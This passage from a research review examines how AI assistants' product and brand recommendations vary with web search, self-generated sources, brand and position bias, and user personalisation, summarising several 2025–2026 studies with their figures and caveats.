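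Oxford also found that products mentioned more often in ChatGPT's cited sources appeared in more of its answers (correlation 0.4), though popularity could also explain this. Visibility Labs sells AI visibility services, so it benefits if companies believe that web pages determine what ChatGPT recommends. This matters less for the list lengths and product counts, which give its customers little reason to buy those services.

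Two other comparisons also found no convergence across repeated requests. In *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, Motger, Franch and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked four commercial models to list 20 apps for a particular purpose, such as making photo collages. Because the number was fixed, shorter lists could not affect the result. They compared the lists using rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top places.

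The average similarity score was 0.823 without search and 0.775 with it, so search made repeated lists slightly less alike. Most of the drop came from Gemini 3 Flash, whose score fell from 0.746 to 0.577. The other three models hardly changed.

The kind of app affected consistency far more than search did. In a larger test without search, the average score was 0.905 for music streaming, where a few famous apps dominate, and 0.298 for changing fonts, where none do. A study mainly of music apps would therefore find consistent answers whether or not the model searched.

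In *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, Vikati and Ong found a larger difference in ChatGPT. They asked it 132 shopping questions three times each. Repeated answers overlapped by 14.4% on average when they came from web search and by 31.2% when they came from training knowledge. For example, when they asked several times for the best travel credit card with no annual fee, ChatGPT recommended three different cards.

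That comparison is weaker because ChatGPT decided when to search. It probably searched more often for products that change quickly, and answers about those products might have varied even without search. Still, the result agrees with the 2025 study of epistemic diversity, in which retrieval widened the range of claims in models' answers.

All of these studies compare answers to the same or similar questions, whereas Ross and Lo compared advice to clients with different needs. Search could make repeated answers more varied and still make advice depend less on each user's needs. If an assistant picks three phones at random from the same ten for everybody, any two answers will usually differ, but the choice won't take into account a user's tremor or budget.

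### When AI answers become sources

Even if search does not make answers more alike now, it could if assistants retrieve articles that draw on their own earlier answers. Graphite, a marketing company that, like Visibility Labs, sells services related to AI visibility, simulated this process. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) describes the method. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.

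For each question, the researchers began with real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. A model answered the question ten times using those pages. The researchers then had it expand one or more of the answers into articles, added the articles to the sources and asked the question again. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds.

Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* illustrates the effect with the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a live video site). At first, Kai Cenat appeared in all ten of GPT-5.2's answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. After five rounds, every answer named exactly the same people, including xQc but not Ninja, whom the model had often mentioned at first.

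The researchers call it collapse when all ten answers to a question about products, people or places name the same ones. For more general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, collapse means that every pair of answers they checked says essentially the same thing.

They tested three versions of the process. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 questions about products, people or places.

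| What happens in each round | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| New articles replace every source | 3% | 88% |
| A new article replaces one source | 3% | 88% |
| A new article joins a pool that the system searches | 2% | 77% |

Across all 1,528 simulations, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6% ended in collapse. Collapse did not occur when the researchers repeated the process without adding articles.

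After an article replaced a single source, 23% of the questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when articles had replaced every source. The model cited 39% of the articles based on its own answers, but only 9% of other AI-generated pages and 7% of pages written by people.

The model's own articles answered the question more directly, which partly explains why it cited them more often. But even among sources that GPT-5.2 rated 5 out of 5 for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited 38% of its own articles and 13% of the original pages. Druck and Smith suspect that models prefer their own answers or style of writing, but their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

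The simulation makes collapse easier than it would be on the real web. Each article came from the model's answer to the same question, and in two of the three versions the model always received that article. Nobody published anything new in the meantime. On the real web, reviewers would test new phones and disagree about them, and the model might find their reviews instead.

The starting figures also suggest that collapse is not yet common. Only 3% of the questions had collapsed before the researchers added an article, even though an AI-text detector classified about 40% of the original sources for these questions as AI-generated. However, the share of AI-generated pages among ChatGPT's sources rose from 38.9% in January 2026 to 42.7% in June, according to Graphite. Pages that repeated the assistant's own earlier answers drove the collapse in the simulation, but nobody knows how many of ChatGPT's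 AI-generated sources do the same.

When the researchers ran the Twitch simulation nine times, different streamers remained on the final list each time, so the list depended partly on chance. Even products, people and places that appeared in every answer at the start disappeared in 7% to 10% of cases. On the real web, many users draw on the same pages, so an accidental early advantage could affect the answers they all get.

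Axios points out that the simulation does not prove that AI search is already collapsing. It asked the companies about the research, but their replies give no evidence either way. OpenAI said that it was "constantly refining" its search indexing, ranking and model behaviour, and Anthropic said, "We are always improving our methods."

Search companies could try to keep answers from becoming more alike by filtering out AI-generated pages or near-duplicates. Graphite doubts that filtering would be reliable, because detectors make mistakes and one missed article can be enough. Detectors would also miss an article that a person wrote after asking ChatGPT which products to include. Removing near-duplicates could hide real agreement, for example if ten reviewers independently preferred the same phone.

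### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether search makes advice converge by giving many users the same assistant, repeating each request, and switching search on and off. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) uses part of this design. The study sends each request ten times for each of several personas (descriptions of different kinds of user). It then subtracts the overlap between repeated answers to the same persona from the overlap between answers to different personas. A result near zero means the persona makes little difference beyond ordinary variation.

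The design may understate how much personas matter. It measures overlap between personas using the brands from ten answers each, but measures overlap within a persona by comparing one half of its ten answers with the other. Larger collections usually match better because they include more of the brands that appear only occasionally. A new experiment should use the same number of answers for both measurements.

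Suppose 500 people with real and varied needs each describe what they want to buy. Researchers send every description to an assistant ten times with search required and ten times without it, in random order on the same day, which produces 10,000 answers. They ask for exactly five products each time and count different names for the same product as one.

They then calculate the overlap between repeated answers to one person and between answers to different people, with and without search. If search raises the overlap between people, the recommendations they receive have become more alike. If search also narrows the gap between the two overlaps, a person's needs make less difference to the advice. If both overlaps rise by the same amount, the assistant has simply become more consistent.

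A third group of runs, in which the assistant decides whether to search, would show how much of the effect reaches people in ordinary use. The researchers should also word one set of requests identically and change only the facts about the user, because small changes in phrasing can greatly alter the recommendations. Repeating the experiment a year later would test Graphite's prediction. If AI answers are feeding back into the web, the answers given with search should have become more alike, while the same models without search should give about the same range of answers as before.

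## Whether shared choices come from the web or from the model

Two people can get the same recommendation because their assistants read the same web pages, or because the models already favoured the same brands before they searched. A search engine with a wider range of results would make recommendations more varied in the first case but do little in the second. Researchers can separate the two causes by giving several models the same product information, or by giving one model several search engines.

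### What models prefer before they search

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products to choose from. One product came from a well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine from brands the researchers had invented. All ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and description. A model that ignored names would have chosen the real brand about 10% of the time, but the models chose it in all 670 trials.

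The preference for real brands was easy to overcome. When an invented brand had clearly better ratings, prices and reviews, the models chose the real one in fewer than 5% of trials. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand needs only 0.075 more stars, or a price 7.3% lower, to be chosen half the time. The preference was hardest to overcome in Claude. With the smallest rating advantage tested, Claude chose the invented brand 22% of the time, compared with 83% for Gemini and 92% for GPT-4o mini.

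Across all the conditions, ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in the models' rankings, and the brand explained 1.2%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, so the brand could matter more in real shops, where close competitors often have similar prices and ratings. Buyers have some reason to put more trust in a company with a track record, but a model that always breaks ties by brand will recommend the same company to every buyer.

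Persuasive text could also overcome the preference for the real brand, as long as only one seller used it. The real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one invented brand cited a made-up clinical trial, but was 94% when all nine invented brands made such claims.

Brand names also affected the choices of the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini when all the products were real. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) wrote factual profiles of competing products and showed them to the models with the brand names visible or hidden. In one version, they told the models that the names were random and carried no information. The same profile still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

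Being well known did not always help a company. Spectrum, a large American cable company, lost 33 percentage points when ChatGPT's model was given its name, while Loopio, a little-known software vendor, gained 16. Chen and Koudas suggest that the model ranked Spectrum lower because the questions were about fibre internet. When given a name, the model seems to use whatever it has learned about the company, good or bad.

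In financial advice, models name investments that the user never mentioned. Fewer than 3% of the people who wrote prompts for *AI Financial Advice* named a particular fund or share, but GPT-5.2 mentioned Vanguard products in 7% of its answers, iShares funds in 3.4% and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin in 1.9%. The paper mentions no search tool when describing its method, so the names probably came from training.

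The model mentioned general kinds of product much more often than brands. It brought up high-yield savings accounts in 59% of answers, though only 3.5% of users had mentioned them, and American government debt in 40%, though only 1% of users had. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice overall. The researchers calculated how risk-averse an investor would have to be for each model's advice to make sense. On economists' usual scale, the result was 5.3 for GPT-5.2 and 5.1 for Gemini. The two companies' models therefore seem to have learned much the same approach to investing, probably without help from search.

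### Different agents on the same page

However, models do not share all their preferences. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where AI agents chose one of eight products on a page. The request was general, and the researchers shuffled the products between trials. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the trials with fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%. Choices could also be very concentrated. For example, the agents never chose staplers from Amazon Basics or Arrow.

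A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. In a second experiment, Allouah and colleagues randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels, and estimated the effect of each. The table shows how often each agent would choose a product in its most and least favoured positions if all eight products were identical, calculated from those estimates. Without position bias, an agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time.

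| Agent | Most favoured position | Chosen | Least favoured position | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, second to fourth columns | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

The model's bias toward certain positions on a page affects which product it picks, but the shop decides which products appear in those positions. If a shop shows everyone its products in the same order, thousands of people who use the same agent could get the same product because of its position. People who use different agents could get different products for an equally poor reason.

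Labels had a more uniform effect. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the agent, so a shop's endorsement could lead different agents to choose the same product. A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance to about 8% or 9%.

Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias. But an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its bias from the bottom row to the top and shifted sales between products. All three models are old, and current agents may behave differently.

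### Where two assistants' recommendations come from

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search on, using 215 commercial prompts. The brands that GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended overlapped by about 0.35 on average, and the result was almost the same in four separate batches. The rerun baseline, from the same team's earlier work, was 0.50 to 0.61.

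If each answer names five brands, an overlap of 0.35 means two different assistants share two or three of them. Two answers from the same assistant share three or four, so switching assistants changes the recommendations more than asking the same one again. The size of this difference is approximate because the same-assistant baseline came from fewer prompts. The researchers work for Unusual, which advises brands on marketing to AI assistants.

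If the web gave every assistant the same list, the overlap would be higher than 0.35. But the two companies use different models and different search tools, so this figure alone is not enough to tell which caused the difference.

Jack and colleagues looked for each recommended brand in the queries the model had written, the addresses of the websites it had retrieved, and the titles and short extracts in the search results. If the brand appeared in none of these, they counted it as a recommendation with no trace in the search record. The table shows the share of such recommendations at two levels of reasoning effort.

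| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 52% |

Half of the brands Claude recommends may come from its training knowledge. Jack and colleagues consider this the leading explanation, but they warn that their method cannot prove it. They did not record the full text of the pages the models opened, so a brand mentioned in the middle of a long article might not appear in their records. They could also miss a brand that a page called by another name. If one company's search tool shows researchers less of what it retrieves, that company's models would seem to rely more on training.

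The method can also make a model seem to rely on training less than it does. It counts a brand as having a trace if the model put the name in its own search query, even if the name came only from training. Chen and Koudas first asked the model behind ChatGPT, without search, which brands it would recommend for each question. When it could search, it included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases if it had already named that brand, and in 11% if it had not. OpenAI's low figures may therefore leave out many brands that the model would have named without searching.

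### Brands that neither assistant finds

Two assistants can recommend different brands and still leave out the same ones. Jack and colleagues checked each prompt against the brands in its sector from a list of 533. They sorted the brands an assistant did not recommend into three groups: those absent from both the search record and the answer, those in the search record but not the answer, and those mentioned in the answer but not recommended.

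In 7,763 cases, neither company's model recommended the brand. The brand was in the same group for both companies in 95.1% of these cases, compared with about 93% expected by chance. Chance agreement is this high because an answer has room for only a few brands, so most of a long list never comes up. The brand was absent from OpenAI's results in 96.8% of the cases and from Anthropic's in 96.1%. If these absences were unrelated, both would occur together in about 0.968 × 0.961 = 93% of cases.

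Jack and colleagues also report the agreement after excluding the 7,313 cases in which neither company's model found the brand. The models agreed in only 14.9% of the remaining 450 cases. This figure understates how often both models omit the same brand, because those omissions are the cases that were excluded.

In the study, OpenAI's model found a brand in 35% of the cases where Anthropic's model had found it (107 of 306), but in only 2% of the cases where Anthropic's model had missed it (144 of 7,457). The two companies' models therefore tend to miss the same brands. A shared web is one possible reason. Another is that some brands in a sector suit a particular question better than others, and any competent assistant would leave out the rest.

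The researchers put more weight on the rise in agreement as brands become less prominent, from 81% for the leading brands to 99.6% for regional ones. They consider this evidence of a shared limit on what assistants can find. But in nearly all the cases where the models agreed about a regional brand, both had missed it. When brands almost never appear, two unrelated assistants would agree about them nearly as often.

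A companion audit, *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), covers about 37,000 runs and gives more detail on well-known and obscure brands. The first column of figures below gives the share of relevant prompts for which a typical brand appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.6's search record, and the second gives the share of brands that appeared at least once in the whole audit. The third compares the recommendations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The fourth compares Claude's recommendations when using Anthropic's search tool with those when using Exa, a different search engine.

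| Brands | Found per prompt | Ever found | Overlap between companies | Overlap between search engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, such as Salesforce | 77% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Established challengers | 60% | 100% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mid-sized brands | 23% | 88% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Specialists | 8% | 52% | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Regional brands | 3% | 48% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The last column comes closest to a test of the web's role, because the model stays the same while the search engine changes. Claude recommended mostly the same leading brands with either engine, but its choice of smaller brands changed more. Claude may recommend the leaders because of its training, or because every search engine returns pages about them. The audit has no baseline showing how much the recommendations in each group vary between identical runs, so some of the change among smaller brands could be ordinary variation.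 The figures for specialists and regional brands also come from few cases.

About half of the specialists and regional brands never appeared. Some of these absences were probably correct, because the audit counted any brand in the right sector as relevant. A French accounting product could therefore count as missing from an answer for a British company. The researchers also based their prominence levels partly on published industry rankings, which may have been in the models' training data and may also appear in search results. A brand's prominence therefore does not show whether it came from the training data or from the search.

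Fame helped a brand appear in the search results more than it helped the brand get recommended once it was there. When the assistants found a leading brand, they recommended it 25% to 41% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. For established challengers, the range was 37% to 52%. If the assistants had simply preferred the most famous names, they would have recommended the leading brands at the higher rate.

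### How search and prior knowledge combine

Chen and Koudas measured the contributions of page content, retrieval and model knowledge separately. Over 90 days, they collected 143,249 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 651 questions about home internet in the United States. They compared pages on the same website to learn why assistants cite some more than others. This kept them from crediting a page's content with citations that were due to the site's popularity.

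For ChatGPT, a page's content and format explained 2.8% of the variation in citations. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions were cited more often, but blocks of frequently asked questions and other popular GEO techniques had no clear effect. To measure retrieval, the researchers sent the questions to ChatGPT's model again through the API, 13 times in all. How often a page appeared in the model's search results, and how often it was near the top, explained 32% of the variation in citations.

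The 32% reflects the model's influence as well as the web's, because the model writes the queries. Among pages with the same search rank, those from websites the model had named without searching had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. The 32% might have been higher if the researchers had measured retrieval throughout the 90 days, because the later searches explained 42% of the variation in citations from the last days of the collection but only 14% in the first two weeks.

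A model can name a brand it learned about in training without citing a page. ChatGPT had retrieved every page it cited, but for 46% of its mentions of brands that the user had not named, none of the cited pages named the brand. Some of these brands could still have come from the web, since ChatGPT retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited only three.

Two people who ask ChatGPT the same question may get answers based on different pages. When the researchers sent a question twice on the same day, the pages it cited overlapped by only 15% on average. If both answers still name the same brands, either many different pages mention those brands or the model tends to name them whichever pages it finds.

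The effect of search also depends on how well the model knows the market. Chen and Koudas repeated their work with 55 questions about a small market for business software, where the vendors are obscure. They also had models rank brands repeatedly, with and without search, and gave each brand a single score based on the results. They checked how often these scores correctly predicted which of two brands a model would put first. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a higher figure means a more stable ranking.

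| Model | Known brands, no search | Known brands, search | Obscure brands, no search | Obscure brands, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75% | 76% | 64% | about 80% |
| Gemini | 92% | 89% | 67% | about 80% |

Search hardly changed the ranking of known brands, which was already stable without it. It made repeated answers about obscure brands more alike, because the models had little information of their own about them. This convergence may be an improvement, since the answers without search were closer to guesswork.

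*From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found a similar combination of old and new information in 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models. The data came from Aiso, a company that monitors how often AI assistants mention its clients. When the models had not searched for a client by name, GPT mentioned the client in 2.8% of answers that did not cite the client's website, and Gemini in 3.8%. In answers that did cite the website, the rates were 49% and 58%.

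When Tannenbaum compared repeated answers to the same prompt, answers that cited a client's website mentioned the client more often, by 40 percentage points for GPT and 49 for Gemini. Using the same prompt controls for how well each client suits the question, which would affect both citations and mentions. Reading the website may lead an assistant to recommend the company, or an assistant already likely to recommend the company may search for its website.

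A client's record in earlier answers was a better predictor of whether the next answer would mention it than the current citations and queries were, and combining the two sources predicted mentions best. Tannenbaum calls this record the "prior", but it does not measure what the model learned in training, because an assistant that finds the same article every week would also mention the same client every week.

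More direct evidence comes from 40 ChatGPT answers that cited no sources. One client's two main rivals appeared in them 30 and 28 times, and the client never appeared. Training is a plausible reason, although ChatGPT may also have used pages it did not cite.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

The evidence is strongest for the claim that models have preferences of their own. Chu and Hou, and Chen and Koudas, changed the names and left the facts the same, so the names must have caused the difference in the models' choices. But both teams used small or older models, and nobody has measured how often real products are similar enough for the name to determine which one a model chooses.

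There is also good evidence that search results affect which lesser-known brands appear in answers. Most of it is correlational, but the Chinese television programme used a fictitious product to show that web pages alone can put a brand into an answer.

There is much weaker evidence that shared pages are the main reason different people get the same advice. In Jeff Oxford's test of ChatGPT, search replaced about 80% of the recommended products, but the answers to each prompt were barely more alike. However, the test counted products rather than brands, so search could have changed most of the products without changing the brands the model usually recommends.

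Researchers could measure how much of the difference between companies comes from search by giving each company's model the pages that the other had retrieved for the same questions. If two models given the same pages overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61 instead of 0.35, different search results would explain most of the gap. If the overlap stayed near 0.35, the models would be the more likely cause. A third run without pages would show how many of the shared brands both models would have named anyway.

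## Whether a user's details still shape the answer

Ross and Lo found that search made different clients' portfolios more alike on three of four models, but the clients' details still affected the advice. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* examines the same issue in shopping, looking at how much the recommended brands change when different kinds of buyer make the same request with web search available.

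The researchers wrote ten short descriptions of buyers, including the founder of a self-funded American company, a procurement executive at a large firm, a small-business owner in London and a British shopper looking for good value. They put one description at the start of each request and kept the rest of the wording the same. GPT-5.4 mini answered eight requests, such as "best CRM software", at two levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered four of them. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for a total of 2,000 answers.

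The table compares the overlap between repeated answers to the same buyer with the overlap between answers to different buyers.

| Model | Same buyer | Different buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | 0.467 | 0.346 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 0.505 | 0.343 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.424 | 0.222 | 0.20 |

For lists of equal length, two sets of Claude's answers to the same buyer share about 60% of their brands, while answers to two different buyers share about 36%. In all three settings, the differences are too large to be chance, and the study's design may understate them.

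The buyer's description still affects the answer when a model can search. The researchers had no independent standard for which brands suited each buyer, so it is less clear whether the changes were improvements. Some changes had an obvious reason. For example, models were more likely to mention lexoffice, a German accounting product, to a German finance manager.

The most famous brands changed little from buyer to buyer. The swap rate, which is 1 minus the overlap between buyers, was 0.20 to 0.29 for category leaders such as Salesforce, but 0.39 to 0.75 for mid-sized brands. On GPT-5.4 mini, established challengers changed even less than the leaders, at 0.05 to 0.13.

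These rates include ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers could not measure reliably for each group. Recommendations of mid-sized brands also changed more than those of leading brands when the same team switched companies or search engines, so they may be less stable regardless of who is asking.

### Does search fix the choice of brands?

Claude responded most to the buyer's description, and in the team's earlier work, about half of the brands it recommended did not appear in the search record. The researchers suggest the two findings are connected. A model that relies on retrieved pages may get much the same short list for everyone, while one that relies on training can draw on what it has learned about which brands different kinds of buyer tend to use.

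The study cannot confirm this, because search was available in every run. Its only evidence is the comparison between Claude and GPT-5.4 mini, which differ in their training and search tools and did not answer the same number of requests. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 mini at high effort could also be due to chance.

Some results seem to go against the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 mini recommended fewer brands without a trace at high effort than at low effort, so under the hypothesis it should have responded less to the buyer at high effort. It seems to have responded more, although this difference could be chance too. Mid-sized brands also changed more on GPT-5.4 mini than on Claude.

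Search can also help a model tailor its advice if the model puts the buyer's details in its query. A search for accounting software for small British firms should return different pages from a search for accounting software in general.

### The language of the question

An assistant can respond strongly to one fact about a user and neglect a more important one. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, asked ChatGPT's public website to recommend accounting software for freelancers, using internet connections in four cities. The table shows how many of six answers named the most-mentioned local product and how many named the most-mentioned global one.

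| Connection | Language | Local product | Global product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | English | 3 | 6 |
| Berlin | German | 6 | 0 |
| Oslo | English | 1 | 6 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | 6 | 0 |
| Istanbul | English | 0 | 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | 6 | 0 |
| Tallinn | English | 0 | 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | 6 | 1 |

A freelancer in Tallinn has to follow Estonian tax rules whatever language she speaks. In two of the six English answers from Tallinn, ChatGPT gave Estonian rules on VAT and electronic invoices as a reason to choose a local system, but then named five foreign products. It had the relevant fact about the user but did not use it to choose the products.

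Location had more influence when the question was in another language. A question asked in Turkish from Berlin produced answers in Turkish that mostly recommended German software. When Żatuchin asked in Russian from Tallinn, four of the six answers named an Estonian product and all six named a global one.

Language made no such difference for project management software. ChatGPT recommended global products such as ClickUp and Asana in every language and never named a domestic one, although Germany and Estonia both have them. Żatuchin suggests that language matters more for products that must comply with national rules, but two kinds of software are too few to establish this.

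The website returned no citations in these tests, so it is unclear whether search caused the effect. An English query might have found reviews written for an international audience, or the model might have learned to associate English with global brands during training. Żatuchin heads a company that sells measurements of brands' visibility in AI answers, and the study gives the company's customers a reason to measure in several languages.

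### Adding a profile to the request

One remedy for an assistant that neglects a user's circumstances is to store a profile of the user and add it to each request. *Personalized Deep Research* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with writing tasks, including Reddit posts and abstracts for scientific papers. A language model compared each generated text with what the person had written and scored, out of 10, how well the generated text's content matched the person's interests and goals.

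| Version | Abstracts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| No search or profile | 4.81 | 4.37 |
| Search | 5.25 | 4.86 |
| Search and profile | 5.38 | 5.32 |
| Retrieval from the user's own documents | 6.04 | 5.78 |
| Full personalised system | 7.82 | 6.29 |

The outside source was a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so the model did not see current web pages or promotional content. In the fourth version, "retrieval" means finding passages in the user's earlier writing. The full system used both sources, created a profile from the user's documents, and split each request into smaller questions that suited the user.

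Search did not lower these answers' scores for personalization. But the first two versions had no profile or earlier writing to draw on, so tailoring cannot explain the improvement between them. Wikipedia probably improved the text in some other way that the judge counted as personalization.

Adding a profile to search raised the scores by only 0.13 and 0.46 points. The user's own documents helped more, which makes sense when the task is to write as that person would. They might help less with advice on choosing a phone, unless the user had written about phones. DeepSeek R1 both wrote and judged the texts, so the scores may be biased towards its own writing.

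### Rewriting the search and asking questions

A user's profile in the conversation does not improve the search results if the model leaves it out of the query. In *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, Yoon and Lee (2026) trained a small model to rewrite the user's request before a research agent received it. The small model could look through stored notes about the user, ask the user a question, or stop and write the new request, but it did not search the web.

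In one example, a user wanted a plan for building a personal brand on social media within six months. Given the original request, the agent searched for YouTube's and Instagram's advice to creators, and for American rules on influencer advertising. In the rewritten request, the user mainly made picture posts for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, drew on behavioural science and wanted to avoid giving medical advice. The agent then searched for Xiaohongshu's image formats and its rules on health content, and for books on behavioural science.

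Yoon and Lee tested the method on 45 requests with two research agents, which they left unchanged. An AI judge's personalisation score rose from 3.70 to 4.35 with OpenAI's Deep Research and from 5.05 to 5.70 with OAgents, an open-source system. The reports' general quality scores also rose slightly with the rewritten requests.

Asking more questions did not always make the reports more personal. The new method asked an average of 4.1 questions per request, while another method asked 12.0 and produced slightly less personal reports. A third method, Mistral-Interact, lowered the personalisation score on both agents, to 3.28 and 4.94. Because each method produced only one report per request, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

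For each request, the researchers thought roughly nine facts about the user should affect the research. A simple rewrite without questions covered 31% of these facts, and the trained model's rewrite, the best method, covered 40%.

The users in this experiment were also simulated by a language model, so the results don't show whether real people would tire of answering questions. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which real users disliked follow-up questions because they had to explain their needs again for every request. Many preferred to tell the system about themselves once.

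### Learning from what a user has done before

An assistant would need to ask fewer questions if it could work out people's preferences from their past behaviour. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents 480 tasks on an online shop, a discussion forum and a map. Each request left out something the agent needed to know, such as whether the user drives or cycles when the task was to find a journey time.

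The agents could search recordings of the user's earlier activity on the websites for the answer. The researchers also call this retrieval, but it covers only stored user data, not the open web. The table shows the range of success rates for six models.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 7–9% |
| Recordings of past activity | 10–16% |
| The user's full profile | 25–68% |
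| Only the preference that mattered | 41–83% |

Scores in the first row are low by design, because the right answer depended on the missing preference. The other rows show how much the form of the information matters. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, completed 68% of the tasks with the full profile and 83% with only the relevant preference. Extra facts about the user seem to have made it harder to pick out the one that mattered.

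The recordings usually showed the user's preference, and people who looked at a sample of them identified it 86% of the time. The agents' retrieval system found the right recording for 72% of tasks, but the agents acted on the right preference in only 23% to 30% of tasks, depending on the model. Even then, they often failed for other reasons, such as clicking the wrong thing or repeating the same steps. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 47% of the tasks in which it had acted on the right preference.

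Given the recordings, Gemini 3 Pro completed 23% of tasks that depended on one preference but only 8% of those that depended on two. The woman who needs a cheap phone that she can hold with shaking hands has at least two requirements, so she should state them rather than expect an agent to infer them from her past purchases. Newer models may be better at this, but the benchmark's results suggest that an explicit profile is much more useful than a record of behaviour.

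Shin and colleagues also gave agents the recordings of a different user with opposite preferences. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 15.6% to 7.5%, about the same as with no information. So the small original gain came from the user's own preferences, not from general hints about how to use the websites.

### What real users notice

AI judges may be poor at telling whether an answer suits a person. Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant that infers a scientist's profile from papers the scientist has chosen, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes the report from the scientific literature. In tests with invented users, AI judges preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. In an early trial, five real users liked the two kinds about equally.

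The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the system. The scientists were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, including statements in their profiles, suggestions and the tailored parts of reports. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed.

Some profiles generalized a fact about one paper to all of a scientist's work. Others used technical terms that did not fit the person's field. Many suggestions were too narrow and would have left out material the scientist wanted. Others strayed from the question. The most common problem with the reports was vagueness.

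Balepur and colleagues next gave four language models a definition and some examples of each error, then asked them to predict whether users would be satisfied. None of the models did better than always guessing the more common answer. A different prompt or a specially trained judge might do better, and shoppers may be easier to predict than scientists. But the result weakens the evidence for the personalised research systems, because AI judges scored them. Personalisation researchers rarely check such scores with the users themselves. Only two of 31 papers on personalisation from a major language-technology conference in 2025 included studies with real users.

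A profile can also change what users do next. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some models remembered earlier conversations or had the person's survey answers, and others had no personal information. People who used the personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the others, an effect that tests of single answers cannot detect.

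### When a profile hides useful options

A personalised answer can leave out things the user would have wanted to know. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 models with 50 user profiles and 100 open-ended questions, such as how to earn extra income. For each question, they collected all the options in the answers and had a language model mark those useful to each user. The table shows the percentage of those useful options that the models included.

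| Model | No user data | Profile | Stored conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 37.0% | 54.4% | 22.1% |
| Average of 13 models | 81.3% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 39.6% |

The researchers call the third condition "retrieval", but the models retrieved the user's earlier conversations and did not search the web. The results do not show, then, whether web search would bring back the missing options.

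Some of the omissions followed stereotypes. On the question about extra income, the models steered people aged 22 or under toward online surveys and small digital tasks. They steered women toward freelance photography and selling crafts, and were less likely to suggest better-paid options to them. People in poor physical health were less likely to hear about consulting, although it is often desk work. This is poor tailoring, because age, sex and illness are weak reasons to withhold these options.

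The percentages probably overstate the harm, because the test penalizes a model for every useful option it leaves out, even though a shorter list can be better. For one question, the language model marked all 13 options as useful for each of five people. An adviser who chose the best five for each person would have scored only 38%.

Raters found the answers almost equally useful, with average scores of 4.6 out of 5 without user data, 4.5 with a profile, and 4.3 with both a profile and stored conversations. The missing options may have been unimportant, or people may rarely miss options they have never seen.

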